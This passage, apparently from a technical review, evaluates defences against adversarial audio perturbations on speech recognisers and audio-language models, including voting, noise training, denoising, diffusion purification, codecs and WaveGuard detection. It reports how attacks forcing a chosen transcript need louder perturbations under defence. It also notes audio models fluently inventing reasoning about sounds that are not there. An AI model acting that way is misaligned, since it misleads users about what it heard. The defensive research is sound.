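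Voting on whole sentences does not work for speech. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no sentence won. They turned instead to ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 for combining different recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts by the time at which each word occurs and picks the most common word at each position. Take three transcripts of one request:

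- set a time for fifteen minutes
- set a timer for fifty minutes
- let a timer for fifteen minutes

The three transcripts all differ, so voting on whole sentences gives a three-way tie. Voting word by word gives the correct result, since "set", "timer" and "fifteen" each get two of the three votes.

They tested this on two recognisers, the older DeepSpeech2 and a newer Transformer model, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 0.02. By their estimate, most clips had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 14 dB at the lower noise level and 7 to 11 dB at the higher. Those ranges are rough, since doubling the amplitude should lower the ratio by 6 dB, not 3. On test-clean without noise, DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 9.7% and the Transformer 5.7%. The table gives the rates with noise, before and after each remedy.

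| Recogniser and remedy | WER, noise 0.01 | WER, noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, no remedy | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech2, ROVER over 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSpeech2, filtering | 17% | 33% |
| DeepSpeech2, noise training | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech2, filtering and ROVER | 14% | 26% |
| DeepSpeech2, noise training and ROVER | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, no remedy | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer, filtering | 9.1% | 19% |
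| Transformer, filtering and ROVER | 8.1% | 15% |

Noise training, one extra round of training on recordings with the same level of noise, recovered 47 of the 53 points that DeepSpeech2 lost at the higher noise level. Filtering, a denoising step related to spectral gating, recovered 30 points without any retraining. Adding filtering to noise training slightly increased the error rates.

ROVER alone recovered only 13 points. Voting corrects errors that vary from copy to copy, but if the noise drowns out an "f" every time, all 16 copies can produce the same wrong word. Using 32 copies instead of 16 made no difference, which fits this explanation. ROVER did better once training had removed the consistent errors. Training and ROVER together brought DeepSpeech2's error rate to 12%, only 2.3 points above its rate without noise.

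In exchange for those 2.3 points, the defence gave a good deal of protection, even against an attacker who knew about it. The attacks could still force the recogniser to output a chosen sentence, but they needed a louder perturbation. Against the undefended DeepSpeech2, the necessary perturbation was 27 dB below the speech, which most people would hardly notice. Against the trained defence at the higher noise level, it was only 8 dB below, which is plainly audible.

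How much of this carries over to assistants depends on their design. An operator of a cascade can run ROVER on the transcripts before the language model receives them, though this takes 16 recognition runs and adds some delay. An audio-language model answers without producing a transcript, and 16 freely worded answers have no matching positions to vote on. The operator could ask the model to transcribe first and answer from the voted transcript, but that would discard everything in the audio except the words. Noise training avoids this problem and was also the more effective remedy.

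Newer models already tolerate more noise without any of these remedies. On the same recordings, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.25% under the mildest noise that Djanibekov and colleagues used. If that noise was Gaussian, its standard deviation was 0.0196, almost the same as the higher level here, at which the Transformer had an error rate of 35% and DeepSpeech2 63%. If it was uniform, the fair comparison is with the lower level, at which the Transformer had 12% and DeepSpeech2 27%.

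### Newer audio-language models

Qwen2-Audio is now an old model and was never strong in noise. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio-language models, includes a transcription test on difficult recordings, where Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 39.9%, against 10.3% for its successor Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o had a rate of 5.3%, while the versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio that processed sound directly had rates of 45% or more. The drop in performance from noise that Djanibekov and colleagues measured is therefore probably near the high end for current systems, though a well-known model won't necessarily do well.

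Spoken answers show the same improvement between generations. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) tests conversation in Mandarin, including with white noise at about three times the power of the speech (−5 dB). Qwen3-Omni kept 98.6% of its clean score, Qwen2.5-Omni 92.0% and an older model, Freeze-Omni, 84.8%. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 5.5% higher with the noise than without it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of about five percent on this test may not be meaningful. Qwen3-Omni's 1.4% loss is well within that range.

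Models handle everyday noise less well than a steady hiss. *RSA-Bench* (2026) overlays recordings with up to four sources of real background sound. In one of its scenes, as the sources went from none to four, accuracy on spoken questions fell from 79.9% to 62.3% for Qwen2-Audio and from 83.8% to 67.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen3-Omni fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, with almost no loss until the third source. A purifier adds its noise to whatever is already in the room, so a television and a running tap may already make as much noise as the model can tolerate.

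Multiple-choice tests can fail to show the damage from noise until it is severe. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added Gaussian white noise to the recordings in several such tests, at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 down to −20 dB. Audio Flamingo 3 and a Qwen2.5 model stayed about as accurate down to 0 dB, then got sharply worse. This may be partly because models can answer some questions without the recording, and Foo and colleagues found such questions to be common. At −20 dB, where the audio is almost pure noise, the models still wrote out reasoning about sounds that were not there on some tests. A voice assistant that can't make out a user's speech through the noise could likewise give a fluent, invented answer instead of asking the user to repeat the question.

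Telling the model to be careful does not reliably prevent this. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) compared a written instruction with a learned prompt, a short series of vectors trained to make answers to clean and disturbed recordings match. The instruction lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in every condition because the model declined to answer more often. The learned prompt made Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni more consistent under most kinds of noise and masking, but had little effect on Audio Flamingo 3, which was already consistent.

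These newer tests measure how well models handle noise, but none of them adds the noise to audio containing a computed perturbation to see whether the noise destroys it. An operator can expect Qwen3-Omni to tolerate more noise than Qwen2-Audio did, but would still have to measure how much noise it takes to stop an attack built for Qwen3-Omni.

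## Testing transcription after denoising

An operator who adds noise to break a perturbation could try to remove the noise before the recording reaches the model, or could use a denoiser alone. The denoiser that Djanibekov and colleagues tried raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on clean speech by less than one point, but other researchers have measured much larger losses in accuracy.

### How a mask denoiser works

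MetricGAN+ is a typical denoiser, and several of the studies below use it. It processes a recording in four steps:

1. The software turns the recording into a grid of time slices and frequencies, much like a mel spectrogram. Every cell holds a magnitude, which is the strength of that frequency in that slice, and a phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle.
2. A neural network takes the magnitudes and predicts a mask. The mask is a grid of numbers, close to 1 in cells that probably contain speech and close to 0 in cells that probably contain noise.
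3. The software multiplies each magnitude by its mask value. A magnitude of 10 becomes 9 under a mask value of 0.9, and 1 under a value of 0.1.
4. The software combines the new magnitudes with the original phases, converts each slice back into sound and joins the slices together.

Spectral gating works in the same way, with a threshold in place of the neural network.

The mask has only one number per cell, so it cannot separate speech from noise inside a cell. Where an "f" and a hiss overlap, turning down the hiss also turns down the "f". Keeping the original phase adds another error, because in cells where the noise was stronger than the speech, the phase comes mostly from the noise. This error remains even when the mask is perfect.

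The training goal of MetricGAN+ also differs from the operator's goal. Its developers trained it to raise PESQ, a formula that predicts how people would rate a recording's sound quality. A denoiser can score well on PESQ and still remove information a recogniser needs.

### Residual noise and processing artifacts

A denoiser's output can differ from clean speech because some noise is left over (residual noise) or because the denoiser has distorted the speech or created new sounds (processing artifacts). Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *How Does End-to-End Speech Recognition Training Impact Speech Enhancement Artifacts?*, use a definition that makes the two measurable. If speech and noise are uncorrelated, it amounts to

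output = a × speech + b × noise + artifact

where a and b are the numbers that bring the first two terms as close to the output as possible. The artifact is whatever remains. An erased "f" counts as an artifact, because no choice of a and b can remove one consonant and keep the rest of the speech.

One study tested a denoiser on CHiME-4, a collection of speech from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. The recogniser used WavLM, an encoder trained on a large amount of speech. The table gives error rates on the real recordings. The two ratios come from simulated mixtures, where the clean speech is known. A higher ratio means less noise or fewer artifacts.

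| Set-up | Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal-to-artifact ratio | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 4.7 dB | no artifacts | 4.8% |
| Denoiser | 21.5 dB | 9.4 dB | 9.4% |
| Denoiser, recogniser retrained on its output | 21.5 dB | 9.4 dB | 8.8% |
| Denoiser retrained to help the recogniser | 16.3 dB | 10.8 dB | 3.9% |

The denoiser cut the noise almost fifty-fold relative to the speech, but the word error rate nearly doubled. Retraining the denoiser to improve recognition left about three times as much noise and about a quarter less artifact, and the error rate fell below the rate without any denoiser. So the original denoiser's artifacts hurt recognition more than its noise reduction helped.

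One likely reason, which De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) suggest in *Too Good to Be True*, is that modern recognisers learn from plenty of noisy speech but very little denoised speech. Iwamoto and colleagues' results support this only in part. On a simpler recogniser without WavLM, the denoiser raised the error rate from 16.4% to 27.1%. Retraining that recogniser on denoised speech lowered the rate to 19.2%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The rest may be due to information that the denoiser destroyed, which training cannot restore. Mixing some of the original recording back into the output also dilutes the artifacts, but it would bring back part of any perturbation.

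### Forty comparisons on medical speech

Chondhekar and colleagues tested MetricGAN+ on mock consultations using four speech recognisers: Whisper Large-v3, NVIDIA's Parakeet, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and Parrotlet-a, EkaCare's model for medical English in India. They added hospital background sound, white noise or short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, each at three levels. With the original recordings, this made ten conditions per recogniser.

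Denoising increased the word error rate in all 40 comparisons, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows the rates before and after denoising at the highest level of each type of noise.

| Recogniser | Background, 10 dB | Short bursts, 10 dB | White noise, amplitude 0.017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 8.8% → 25.8% | 8.0% → 17.7% | 16.2% → 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% → 16.8% | 10.1% → 13.3% | 15.6% → 27.5% |
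| Gemini | 7.3% → 12.3% | 6.4% → 9.5% | 11.2% → 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% → 9.2% | 3.5% → 6.9% | 7.7% → 22.5% |

Whisper transcribed recordings with background sound well, but denoising them raised its error rate from 8.82% to 25.83%, or about one more wrong word in every six. Gemini was one of the two recognisers least affected by noise, but it did worst of all on white-noise recordings after denoising. A recogniser's tolerance for noise is therefore a poor predictor of its tolerance for denoising artifacts.

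The most important result for purification is that denoising the original recordings, which had no added noise, raised the error rate by 1.32 to 3.19 points, depending on the recogniser. A user in a quiet room would see roughly the same increase. For the assistant with a million ten-word requests a day, that would mean between 132,000 and 319,000 extra word errors a day. The increase could be smaller for everyday requests, since drug names are harder to guess from context than the words in a request for a timer.

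The 40 results are not independent, because they all come from the same 500 recordings. They also do not cover other denoisers, and Chondhekar and colleagues say that diffusion models or denoisers trained together with a recogniser might behave differently.

### From wrong words to wrong answers

A language model can sometimes work out a request from a poor transcript. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) measured how often this fails after denoising. They added noise at 10 dB to 2,974 recorded assistant commands, then used Whisper to transcribe each one with and without MetricGAN+ denoising. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then sorted each transcript into one of 77 intents, such as a request for a train ticket or a question of fact.

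Compared with the original recordings, noise alone changed the intent of 13.5% of commands, and noise followed by the denoiser changed 31.8%. Some of these changes corrected earlier mistakes, so the share of commands that went from the right intent to a wrong one is a better measure. That share was 6.0% with noise alone and 18.9% with noise followed by the denoiser.

The word error rate rose less sharply, from 53.1% to 64.7%, but it is a poor measure here because Whisper got about half the words wrong even on the original recordings.

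Many of the lost commands were transcribed as small talk. "Recommend a movie for me" became "Thank you", and a question about the capital of Kazakhstan became "This is a caption for Justin". Nearly half of the commands that went from right to wrong were assigned to two catch-all categories, one for greetings and one for odd remarks. These transcripts are fluent English, so an operator could not find the failures by searching for garbled text.

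Sound quality scores would not reveal the changed intents. The average PESQ score rose from 1.76 to 1.94 after denoising, while the share of changed intents more than doubled. Fela and Mowlaee also checked whether any of six quality measures could predict which individual commands would fail. Within a single condition, the strongest correlation was 0.34. A tester therefore has to measure transcripts or answers directly.

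### Adding white noise and then removing it

Some purifiers add white noise and then denoise, which puts every recording in the condition where MetricGAN+ did the most harm. In the medical test, denoising raised the error rate by an average of 16.17 points on recordings with added white noise, compared with 4.26 for background sound, 3.05 for short bursts and 2.06 for the original recordings.

Whisper's error rate was about 6.5% on the original recordings, 16.2% after the strongest white noise was added, and 51.1% after the denoiser tried to remove that noise. The noise raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points, and the denoising raised it by another 35. A purifier that only added noise would have caused less than a quarter of the total increase.

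MetricGAN+ was a bad match for this job, however. It was trained on the VoiceBank dataset, where the noise comes mostly from places like kitchens, cafeterias and cars, and none of it is white noise. A denoiser trained on the same noise that the purifier adds should do better.

The effect of denoising also depends on the recogniser. Olivier and Raj found that filtering the audio after adding noise recovered more than half of the accuracy DeepSpeech2 lost, but DeepSpeech2 is an old model. De Oliveira and colleagues compared older and newer recognisers on 30 recordings with real background noise at −2.5 to 10 dB. They also had 20 people transcribe samples of the same material. In the table, NCSN++M is a denoiser that predicts the clean speech in one pass, and SGMSE+ is a diffusion denoiser. The word error rates are averages over clips, with each clip capped at 100%.

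| Listener | Noisy recording | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% |
| QuartzNet (older) | 41.8% | 28.8% | 40.3% |
| wav2vec2 (older) | 29.8% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| Parakeet | 5.0% | 10.2% | 26.6% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 5.9% | 8.6% | 22.1% |

QuartzNet and wav2vec2 made so many errors on noisy speech that even an imperfect denoiser helped. Parakeet and Whisper had little room to improve, so denoising mostly made their transcripts worse. People also found the speech harder to understand after denoising, so the losses are unlikely to come only from how recognisers learn.

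*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) found the same problem with SAM-Audio, a newer and more general model that isolates whatever sound the user names in a text prompt. The study used it to extract speech from noisy English and Bengali recordings, then transcribed the results with five sizes of Whisper. Error rates rose in all ten comparisons. For example, Whisper base went from 10.53% to 21.66% on English, and Whisper large-v3 from 65.83% to 77.35% on Bengali. Errors rose on English even though the processed recordings were closer to the clean originals on a standard signal measure, which improved from 32.28 to 35.99 dB on average.

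Six of the ten comparisons deserve little weight because Whisper's error rate was already above 100% before SAM-Audio processed the audio. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 119% on the raw English recordings, compared with 16% for the tiny version, so something probably went wrong in the set-up. In the four credible comparisons, the error rate rose by 9 to 12 points after denoising. Islam and colleagues could run only the small version of SAM-Audio, and a larger one may do less damage.

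### Diffusion purifiers on clean speech

Diffusion purifiers avoid one of MetricGAN+'s weaknesses because their networks learn to remove the same Gaussian noise that the purifier adds. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced the design with AudioPure, which adds little noise and so needs only the last part of a diffusion model's denoising process.

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a purifier of this design on whole sentences. They took 900 short, medium and long sentences from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and computed a perturbation for each, meant to make the recogniser Deep Speech output a chosen phrase. Purification strength is the number of noise steps, and their noise schedule implies a standard deviation of 0.010 after one step and 0.017 after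 two. The table gives the results for sentences of three to four seconds. Character error rate is calculated like word error rate, but on letters instead of words.

| Noise steps | Noise, standard deviation | Character error rate, clean speech | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 14.0% | 90.7% |
| 1 | 0.010 | 24.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.017 | 32.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.039 | 49.0% | 0% |

The first step stopped almost every attack but worsened results on clean speech by 10.3 points. The second stopped the remaining 0.3% but worsened results on clean speech by another 8.4 points, which is a poor trade-off for almost any assistant. The weakest setting was already strong enough, as with the white noise on Qwen2-Audio, though neither test included an adaptive attack.

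Kühne and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the attacker's phrase exactly, so a failed attack could still garble the user's request. After two purification steps, the attacker's command no longer got through, but Deep Speech transcribed only 39.7% of the characters correctly in attacked medium-length sentences, compared with 67.3% in clean ones.

The tests did not include Deep Speech on recordings with the noise added but not removed, so the results don't show whether the removal step helped. This control is easy to run, and any test of a purifier that adds and then removes noise should include it. If the recogniser does as well on the noisy recording as on the denoised one, the operator can drop the denoiser.

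Deep Speech is also outdated, and Whisper would probably lose less accuracy when clean speech is denoised. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech*, De Groot, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran two diffusion denoisers, SGMSE and StoRM, on recordings of people without a speech disorder and transcribed the results with Whisper-Turbo. On full sentences, the character error rate rose only from 1.3% to 1.6% with either denoiser. On single words, SGMSE made almost no difference, but StoRM raised the rate from 18.2% to 24.5%.

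Neither denoiser is a purifier, though, and neither test included an attack. In De Oliveira and colleagues' results, a diffusion denoiser raised Parakeet's error rate from 5.0% to 26.6% on speech at 10 dB or worse. Two noise steps in Kühne and colleagues' purifier bring ordinary speech to about 9 dB, so purification turns every user's speech into the kind of recording on which a diffusion denoiser has done badly. A network trained for exactly that noise may do better, but these studies don't show whether it does with current recognisers.

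### Denoisers that helped

Some denoisers improve recognition, even for modern models. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (Chou, Foley and colleagues, 2026) tested three denoisers on speech recorded inside MRI scanners, which are extremely loud. The tests used five collections of recordings, most of which had already gone through some noise cancellation, and three recognisers: Whisper Large v3, Cohere Transcribe and Qwen3-ASR.

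RE-USE, a model from NVIDIA trained on many kinds of degraded audio, lowered the error rate in 11 of 15 comparisons. The gains were small, with a median of 0.23 points, and only three were clearly larger than chance. An older model called Denoiser raised the error rate in 13 of the 15, by a median of 3.54 points, and nine of those increases were clearly larger than chance. A third model, PASE, lowered the error rate in five comparisons and raised it in nine.

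RE-USE is therefore the best argument that a denoiser need not make transcription much worse. But its gains came on recordings that still contained scanner noise. Chou and colleagues also ran all three denoisers on clean laboratory speech and compared the speech sounds that an automatic system detected before and after. The denoisers changed between 3% and 5% of the sounds, with RE-USE changing about 4%. They didn't measure word errors on this clean speech, so the effect on transcription for a user in a quiet room is unknown. They also didn't test whether RE-USE removes perturbations.

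Denoising also helped some people with dysarthria, which weakens control of the speech muscles and can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or ALS. De Groot and colleagues applied Noisereduce, a simple signal-processing denoiser, to recordings of single words by 15 speakers with the disorder, and Whisper-Turbo's character error rate fell from 165.2% to 104.5%. The recordings contain a steady background noise, which a simple filter removes easily. The error rate fell less with the two diffusion denoisers, to 115.2% with StoRM and 133.6% with SGMSE.

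An error rate of 104.5% is still too high to be useful in practice. Training Whisper on dysarthric speech lowered it to 43.0% without a denoiser, and adding Noisereduce to that training gave 43.6%, so denoising no longer helped.

### Speakers who lose more than others

Denoising made transcription much worse for speakers with dysarthria when the same researchers tested sentences instead of single words. On a second collection, TORGO, Noisereduce raised the character error rate for these speakers' sentences from 22.7% to 38.2%, but only from 1.3% to 1.4% for speakers without dysarthria. An operator who tested only typical speakers would conclude that the denoiser did almost no harm.

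De Groot and colleagues think that what Whisper has learned about language already helps it transcribe unclear sentences, so a denoiser adds little. Dysarthric speech also contains weak and irregular sounds, some of which a denoiser may well treat as noise. Most requests to an assistant are sentences, but some, such as "stop" and "next", are single words.

A speaker's first language also makes a difference. Chou and colleagues compared 48 speakers whose first language was English with 27 whose first language was not. Denoiser raised the word error rate by 1.1 to 2.3 points for the first group, depending on the recogniser, and by 3.5 to 5.5 points for the second. RE-USE narrowed the difference between the groups with two recognisers and widened it with Whisper. The margins of error are wide because there were so few speakers, but Denoiser raised the error rate more for the second group with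 all three recognisers.

The results for children are less consistent. Denoiser raised Qwen3-ASR's error rate from 33.3% to 38.6% for eleven children, but by only about 1.3 points for three adults recorded in the same way. It lowered Whisper's error rate for the children from 49.8% to 44.2%.

Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *DENOASR*, ran several denoisers on lectures, TED talks, European Parliament speeches and read sentences, and measured the gap between the median error rates of male and female speakers. MetricGAN+ widened the gap from 2.68 to 3.88 points with NVIDIA's NeMo recogniser and left it almost unchanged with Whisper. DEMUCS, another neural denoiser, narrowed Whisper's gap from 2.28 to 1.74 points and left NeMo's unchanged.

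Manual checks showed that denoising helped recordings that were hard to understand and harmed those that were already clear. The researchers therefore denoised only recordings below a threshold of estimated intelligibility. On the parliamentary speeches, this reduced Whisper's gap between speaker groups from 0.22 points to zero, but raised the overall error rate from 6.52% to 7.14%. A tester who reported only the gap would count the method as a success. Reporting each group's error rate with and without the purifier would reveal the increase and show an operator which users would lose the most.

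## Testing transcription after compression, downsampling and smoothing

A denoiser estimates which parts of a recording are speech, and its wrong estimates do much of the damage. Compression, downsampling and smoothing remove certain kinds of detail from every recording without making such an estimate, so a tester can predict part of the damage from what each operation removes.

### What each operation discards

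MP3 and its successor AAC rely on a model of human hearing. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes the limits of hearing that such a model includes. People cannot hear a tone below a certain loudness, and that threshold is much higher for very low and very high pitches. A loud tone also hides quieter tones at nearby pitches, and for a few hundred milliseconds afterwards it hides faint sounds at its own pitch. The encoder computes these thresholds for each short slice of sound and stores whatever falls below them coarsely or not at all.

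Opus, the usual codec for live voice on the web, compresses speech by predicting each sample from the samples just before it. It stores the settings of the prediction and a rough version of the prediction error, and shapes the error that remains so that the speech masks it. At low bitrates, Opus switches to a mode that discards all frequencies above 4 kHz, according to *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025).

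A neural codec stores audio as a short list of learned codes. *Decoder-Side Semantic Conditioning for Low-Bitrate Neural Speech Compression* (Bai, Lu and Guo, 2025) uses a version of the open codec DAC that turns every 320 samples, a fiftieth of a second, into one vector. The codec replaces that vector with the closest entry in a learned table of 1,024. It then replaces the remaining difference with the closest entry in another table, and repeats this with as many tables as the bitrate allows. Picking one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so each table uses 50 × 10 = 500 bits per second. At 1 kbps (1,000 bits per second), the codec stores two table entries for each fiftieth of a second. The uncompressed recording takes 256 kbps.

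Downsampling from 16 kHz to 8 kHz removes everything above 4 kHz, which is half the new rate.

Smoothing with an average works like a leaky version of downsampling. At 16 kHz, averaging each sample with its two neighbours multiplies the amplitude of a tone at frequency f by

|1 + 2 cos(2πf ÷ 16,000)| ÷ 3

At a 16 kHz sampling rate, a three-sample moving average has a gain of 0.95 at 1 kHz, 0.33 at 4 kHz and zero at about 5.3 kHz. Averaging over five samples lowers the first zero to 3.2 kHz, well inside the range that carries speech. A median filter, which takes the middle value instead of the average, removes isolated spikes and leaves slow waves almost unchanged. Recent codec studies do not cover smoothing, so the closest evidence of how much it harms transcription comes from measurements of band-limited speech.

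### Losing everything above 4 kHz

Suppose a user booking theatre seats asks for "Row S". The vowel in the letter's name lies almost entirely below 4 kHz and survives downsampling to 8 kHz. The hiss of the "s" has most of its power above 4 kHz, which downsampling removes, and the weak sound that is left resembles an "f". The assistant may well book Row F. People have the same trouble on the phone, which is why they say "S as in Sam".

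Downsampling also removes much of the faint "f" and "th" sounds, but "sh" peaks at around 3 kHz and mostly survives. Transcription may therefore confuse pairs like "sail" and "fail", "sick" and "thick", or "pass" and "path". A final "s" may also become too faint to detect, so "lights" is transcribed as "light".

The recogniser loses a large part of its input when a recording contains nothing above 4 kHz. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026), a study of Arabic dialects, reports that 43% of the 128 mel bins in Whisper's spectrogram peak above that frequency, so they carry no signal in such a recording.

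*CIS-BWE* (2025) reports that the old recogniser DeepSpeech had a word error rate on clearly read English sentences of 2.1% at 16 kHz, 6.14% at 8 kHz and 90% at 4 kHz, which leaves nothing above 2 kHz. *ufakzeka-kulak* (2026) tested a small Turkish recogniser on three test sets converted to telephone quality (8 kHz, with each sample coarsely rounded). The word error rate rose by 3.7 to 4.9 points, and the intervals for all three increases were well above zero. Larger versions of Whisper would probably lose less accuracy, since they have more capacity to use context.

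### Detail that listeners do not miss

A codec tuned to human hearing can remove detail that a recogniser uses. The makers of LAME, a common MP3 encoder, tuned its model of human hearing using listening tests, according to *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025). Such tests don't measure what a recogniser needs.

Eisenhofer and colleagues found that an ordinary recogniser used sound that people cannot hear. Their filter deletes every spectrogram cell whose strength is at or below the hearing threshold plus a margin, Φ. With Φ at zero, the filter removes only sound that people cannot hear, and higher values remove audible sound as well. A recogniser that they trained on filtered speech stayed accurate on ordinary recordings. At very high values of Φ, they could no longer construct a working attack, but accuracy on ordinary speech fell.

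One likely reason is that speech models take the logarithm of the energy in each mel bin. A tenfold drop in a faint bin therefore changes the input as much as a tenfold drop in a loud one, although a listener might notice only the second.

Listening tests and word error rates can also rank repairs differently. *NoLACE* (Büthe, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to improve speech that Opus had compressed to 6 kbps. Listeners gave the highest marks to a method that resynthesized the speech, but it raised the word error rate slightly, from 3.08% to 3.26%. Two lighter filters lowered the rate to 2.46% and 2.56%, reversing about half of the increase caused by Opus. Nobody has shown whether such a filter would also restore part of a perturbation.

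*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared a mobile-phone codec with one for emergency-service radio, adding transmission errors to both. People did better with the phone codec at every error level, but Whisper did better with the radio codec when the errors were mild.

Quality scores can miss the loss of high frequencies. In *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions* (2025), a standard speech-quality score hardly changed when the upper limit of a car microphone fell to 4 kHz. An operator who relied on that score would conclude that downsampling to 8 kHz was harmless.

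### Word errors at each bitrate

The table combines two tests. Büthe and colleagues ran a large recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit on LibriSpeech's clean test set, where its word error rate was 2.01% without a codec. Bai and colleagues used Whisper's medium English version, which had a word error rate of 4.25% on uncompressed speech. They trained their copy of DAC on LibriSpeech, so it may do worse on speech recorded in a car or a kitchen.

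| Bitrate | Opus, SpeechBrain | Opus, Whisper | DAC, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 2.01% | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| 20 kbps | 2.03% | not tested | not tested |
| 12 kbps | 2.07% | not tested | not tested |
| 9 kbps | 2.15% | not tested | not tested |
| 6 kbps | 3.08% | 5.31% | not tested |
| 3 kbps | not tested | 8.69% | 4.47% |
| 2 kbps | not tested | not tested | 4.87% |
| 1 kbps | not tested | not tested | 8.14% |

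With Opus, errors start to rise noticeably between 9 and 6 kbps. Both recognisers lost about 1.1 points at 6 kbps, and Whisper lost 4.4 points at 3 kbps. The assistant with a million ten-word requests a day would make about 6,000 more word errors daily with Opus at 12 kbps and about 107,000 more at 6 kbps. DAC did little harm down to 2 kbps but a lot at 1 kbps.

The threshold depends on the recogniser. At 12 kbps, the small Turkish model in *ufakzeka-kulak* lost 0.4 to 1.4 points, while the SpeechBrain model lost almost nothing. At 6 kbps, the Turkish model lost 5.2 to 8.0 points. If Opus dropped everything above 4 kHz at 6 kbps, the missing frequencies may explain at least half of that loss, because the same model lost 3.7 to 4.9 points from telephone quality alone.

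Older recognisers were even more sensitive. *Multi-channel Acoustic Modeling using Mixed Bitrate OPUS Compression* (2020) reports that a recogniser trained on uncompressed audio made 2.4% more errors, in relative terms, with Opus at 128 kbps per channel. The SpeechBrain model lost about 3% in relative terms at less than a tenth of that bitrate, though its task, transcribing audiobooks, was easier.

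EnCodec was the codec that worked best as a defence for Sadasivan and colleagues. In *Codec-SUPERB*, Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) measured how it affects transcription by Whisper-large. The error rate was 2.96% without the codec, 3.49% at 6 kbps, 4.34% at 3 kbps and 9.21% at 1.5 kbps.

These thresholds differ between neural codecs. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) compared several on LibriSpeech. At roughly 1 kbps, the word error rate was 5.52% with Mimi, 7.77% with BigCodec and 11.37% with WavTokenizer. DAC's was 5.25%, slightly better than Mimi's, but at 6 kbps, more than five times the bitrate.

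How often a codec updates its codes also affects transcription. WavTokenizer's error rate more than doubled, to 24.36%, in a version with 40 updates a second instead of 75. The burst of a "t" can last only 10 milliseconds, while at 40 updates a second each code covers 25 milliseconds. But a codec designed for a low update rate can still preserve words, as Mimi does with 12.5 updates a second.

Bai and colleagues improved DAC by training its first table to imitate HuBERT, a speech model whose internal values mostly reflect speech sounds, and by using those codes to guide the reconstruction. At 0.95 kbps, their codec gave Whisper an error rate of 4.45%, against 8.14% for plain DAC at 1 kbps. An operator can therefore compress speech about 270-fold with few transcription errors, at least on speech like the codec's training data. A separate test is needed to show whether such a codec removes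 perturbations better than an ordinary one.

### Answers from audio-language models

Compression degrades answers to questions about a recording less than it degrades transcripts. In *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, Ivry (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o 4.5 multiple-choice questions before and after compressing the recordings with EnCodec. For the main test of Qwen2-Audio, Ivry chose the bitrate using 1,600 recordings and measured the damage on 5,580 others, so that chance results in the test could not influence the choice.

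At the chosen 3 kbps, Qwen2-Audio's error rate rose by 2.6 percentage points overall. On the 1,991 speech questions it rose by only 0.45 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.8, which is consistent with no loss. Most of the overall increase came from questions about other sounds. At 12 kbps, on a different set of 6,400 recordings, the overall error rate rose by 0.6 points for Qwen2-Audio and 0.5 for MiniCPM-o, and chance could explain either increase.

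Whisper's word errors rose by almost half with EnCodec at 3 kbps, but answers to questions about speech did not get much worse. A multiple-choice question about a conversation seldom depends on one consonant, and the answer options help the model. A request to call a particular contact has no such options, so an operator whose assistant makes calls should judge a purification method by the errors on names.

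### What WaveGuard assumed about ordinary speech

Researchers defended speech recognisers with these same operations long before audio-language models were common. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used them to detect attacks. Their system transcribes each recording as it arrived and again after a transformation, and it flags an attack if

number of letters to change ÷ length of the longer transcript > t

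where t is a threshold that the operator sets. An ordinary user whose recording passes can keep the transcript of the unaltered sound. The cost to users is then the share of ordinary requests that the system flags by mistake, plus the computing time for a second transcript.

The method assumes that small changes to an ordinary recording barely change its transcript. Hussain and colleagues reported that most of their five transformations, at well-chosen settings, reliably separated attacks from ordinary recordings. This is evidence that ordinary transcripts stayed similar, not that they were correct, so it doesn't give the word error rate for an operator who sends the transformed recording to the model.

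A threshold for the percentage of characters changed that suits long sentences could flag many short commands. If "Row S" becomes "Row F", one of five characters has changed, or 20%. A one-character error in a 40-character sentence changes 2.5%.

The later bitrate measurements show that whether the assumption holds also depends on the recogniser, since the same Opus setting can affect one mildly and another severely.

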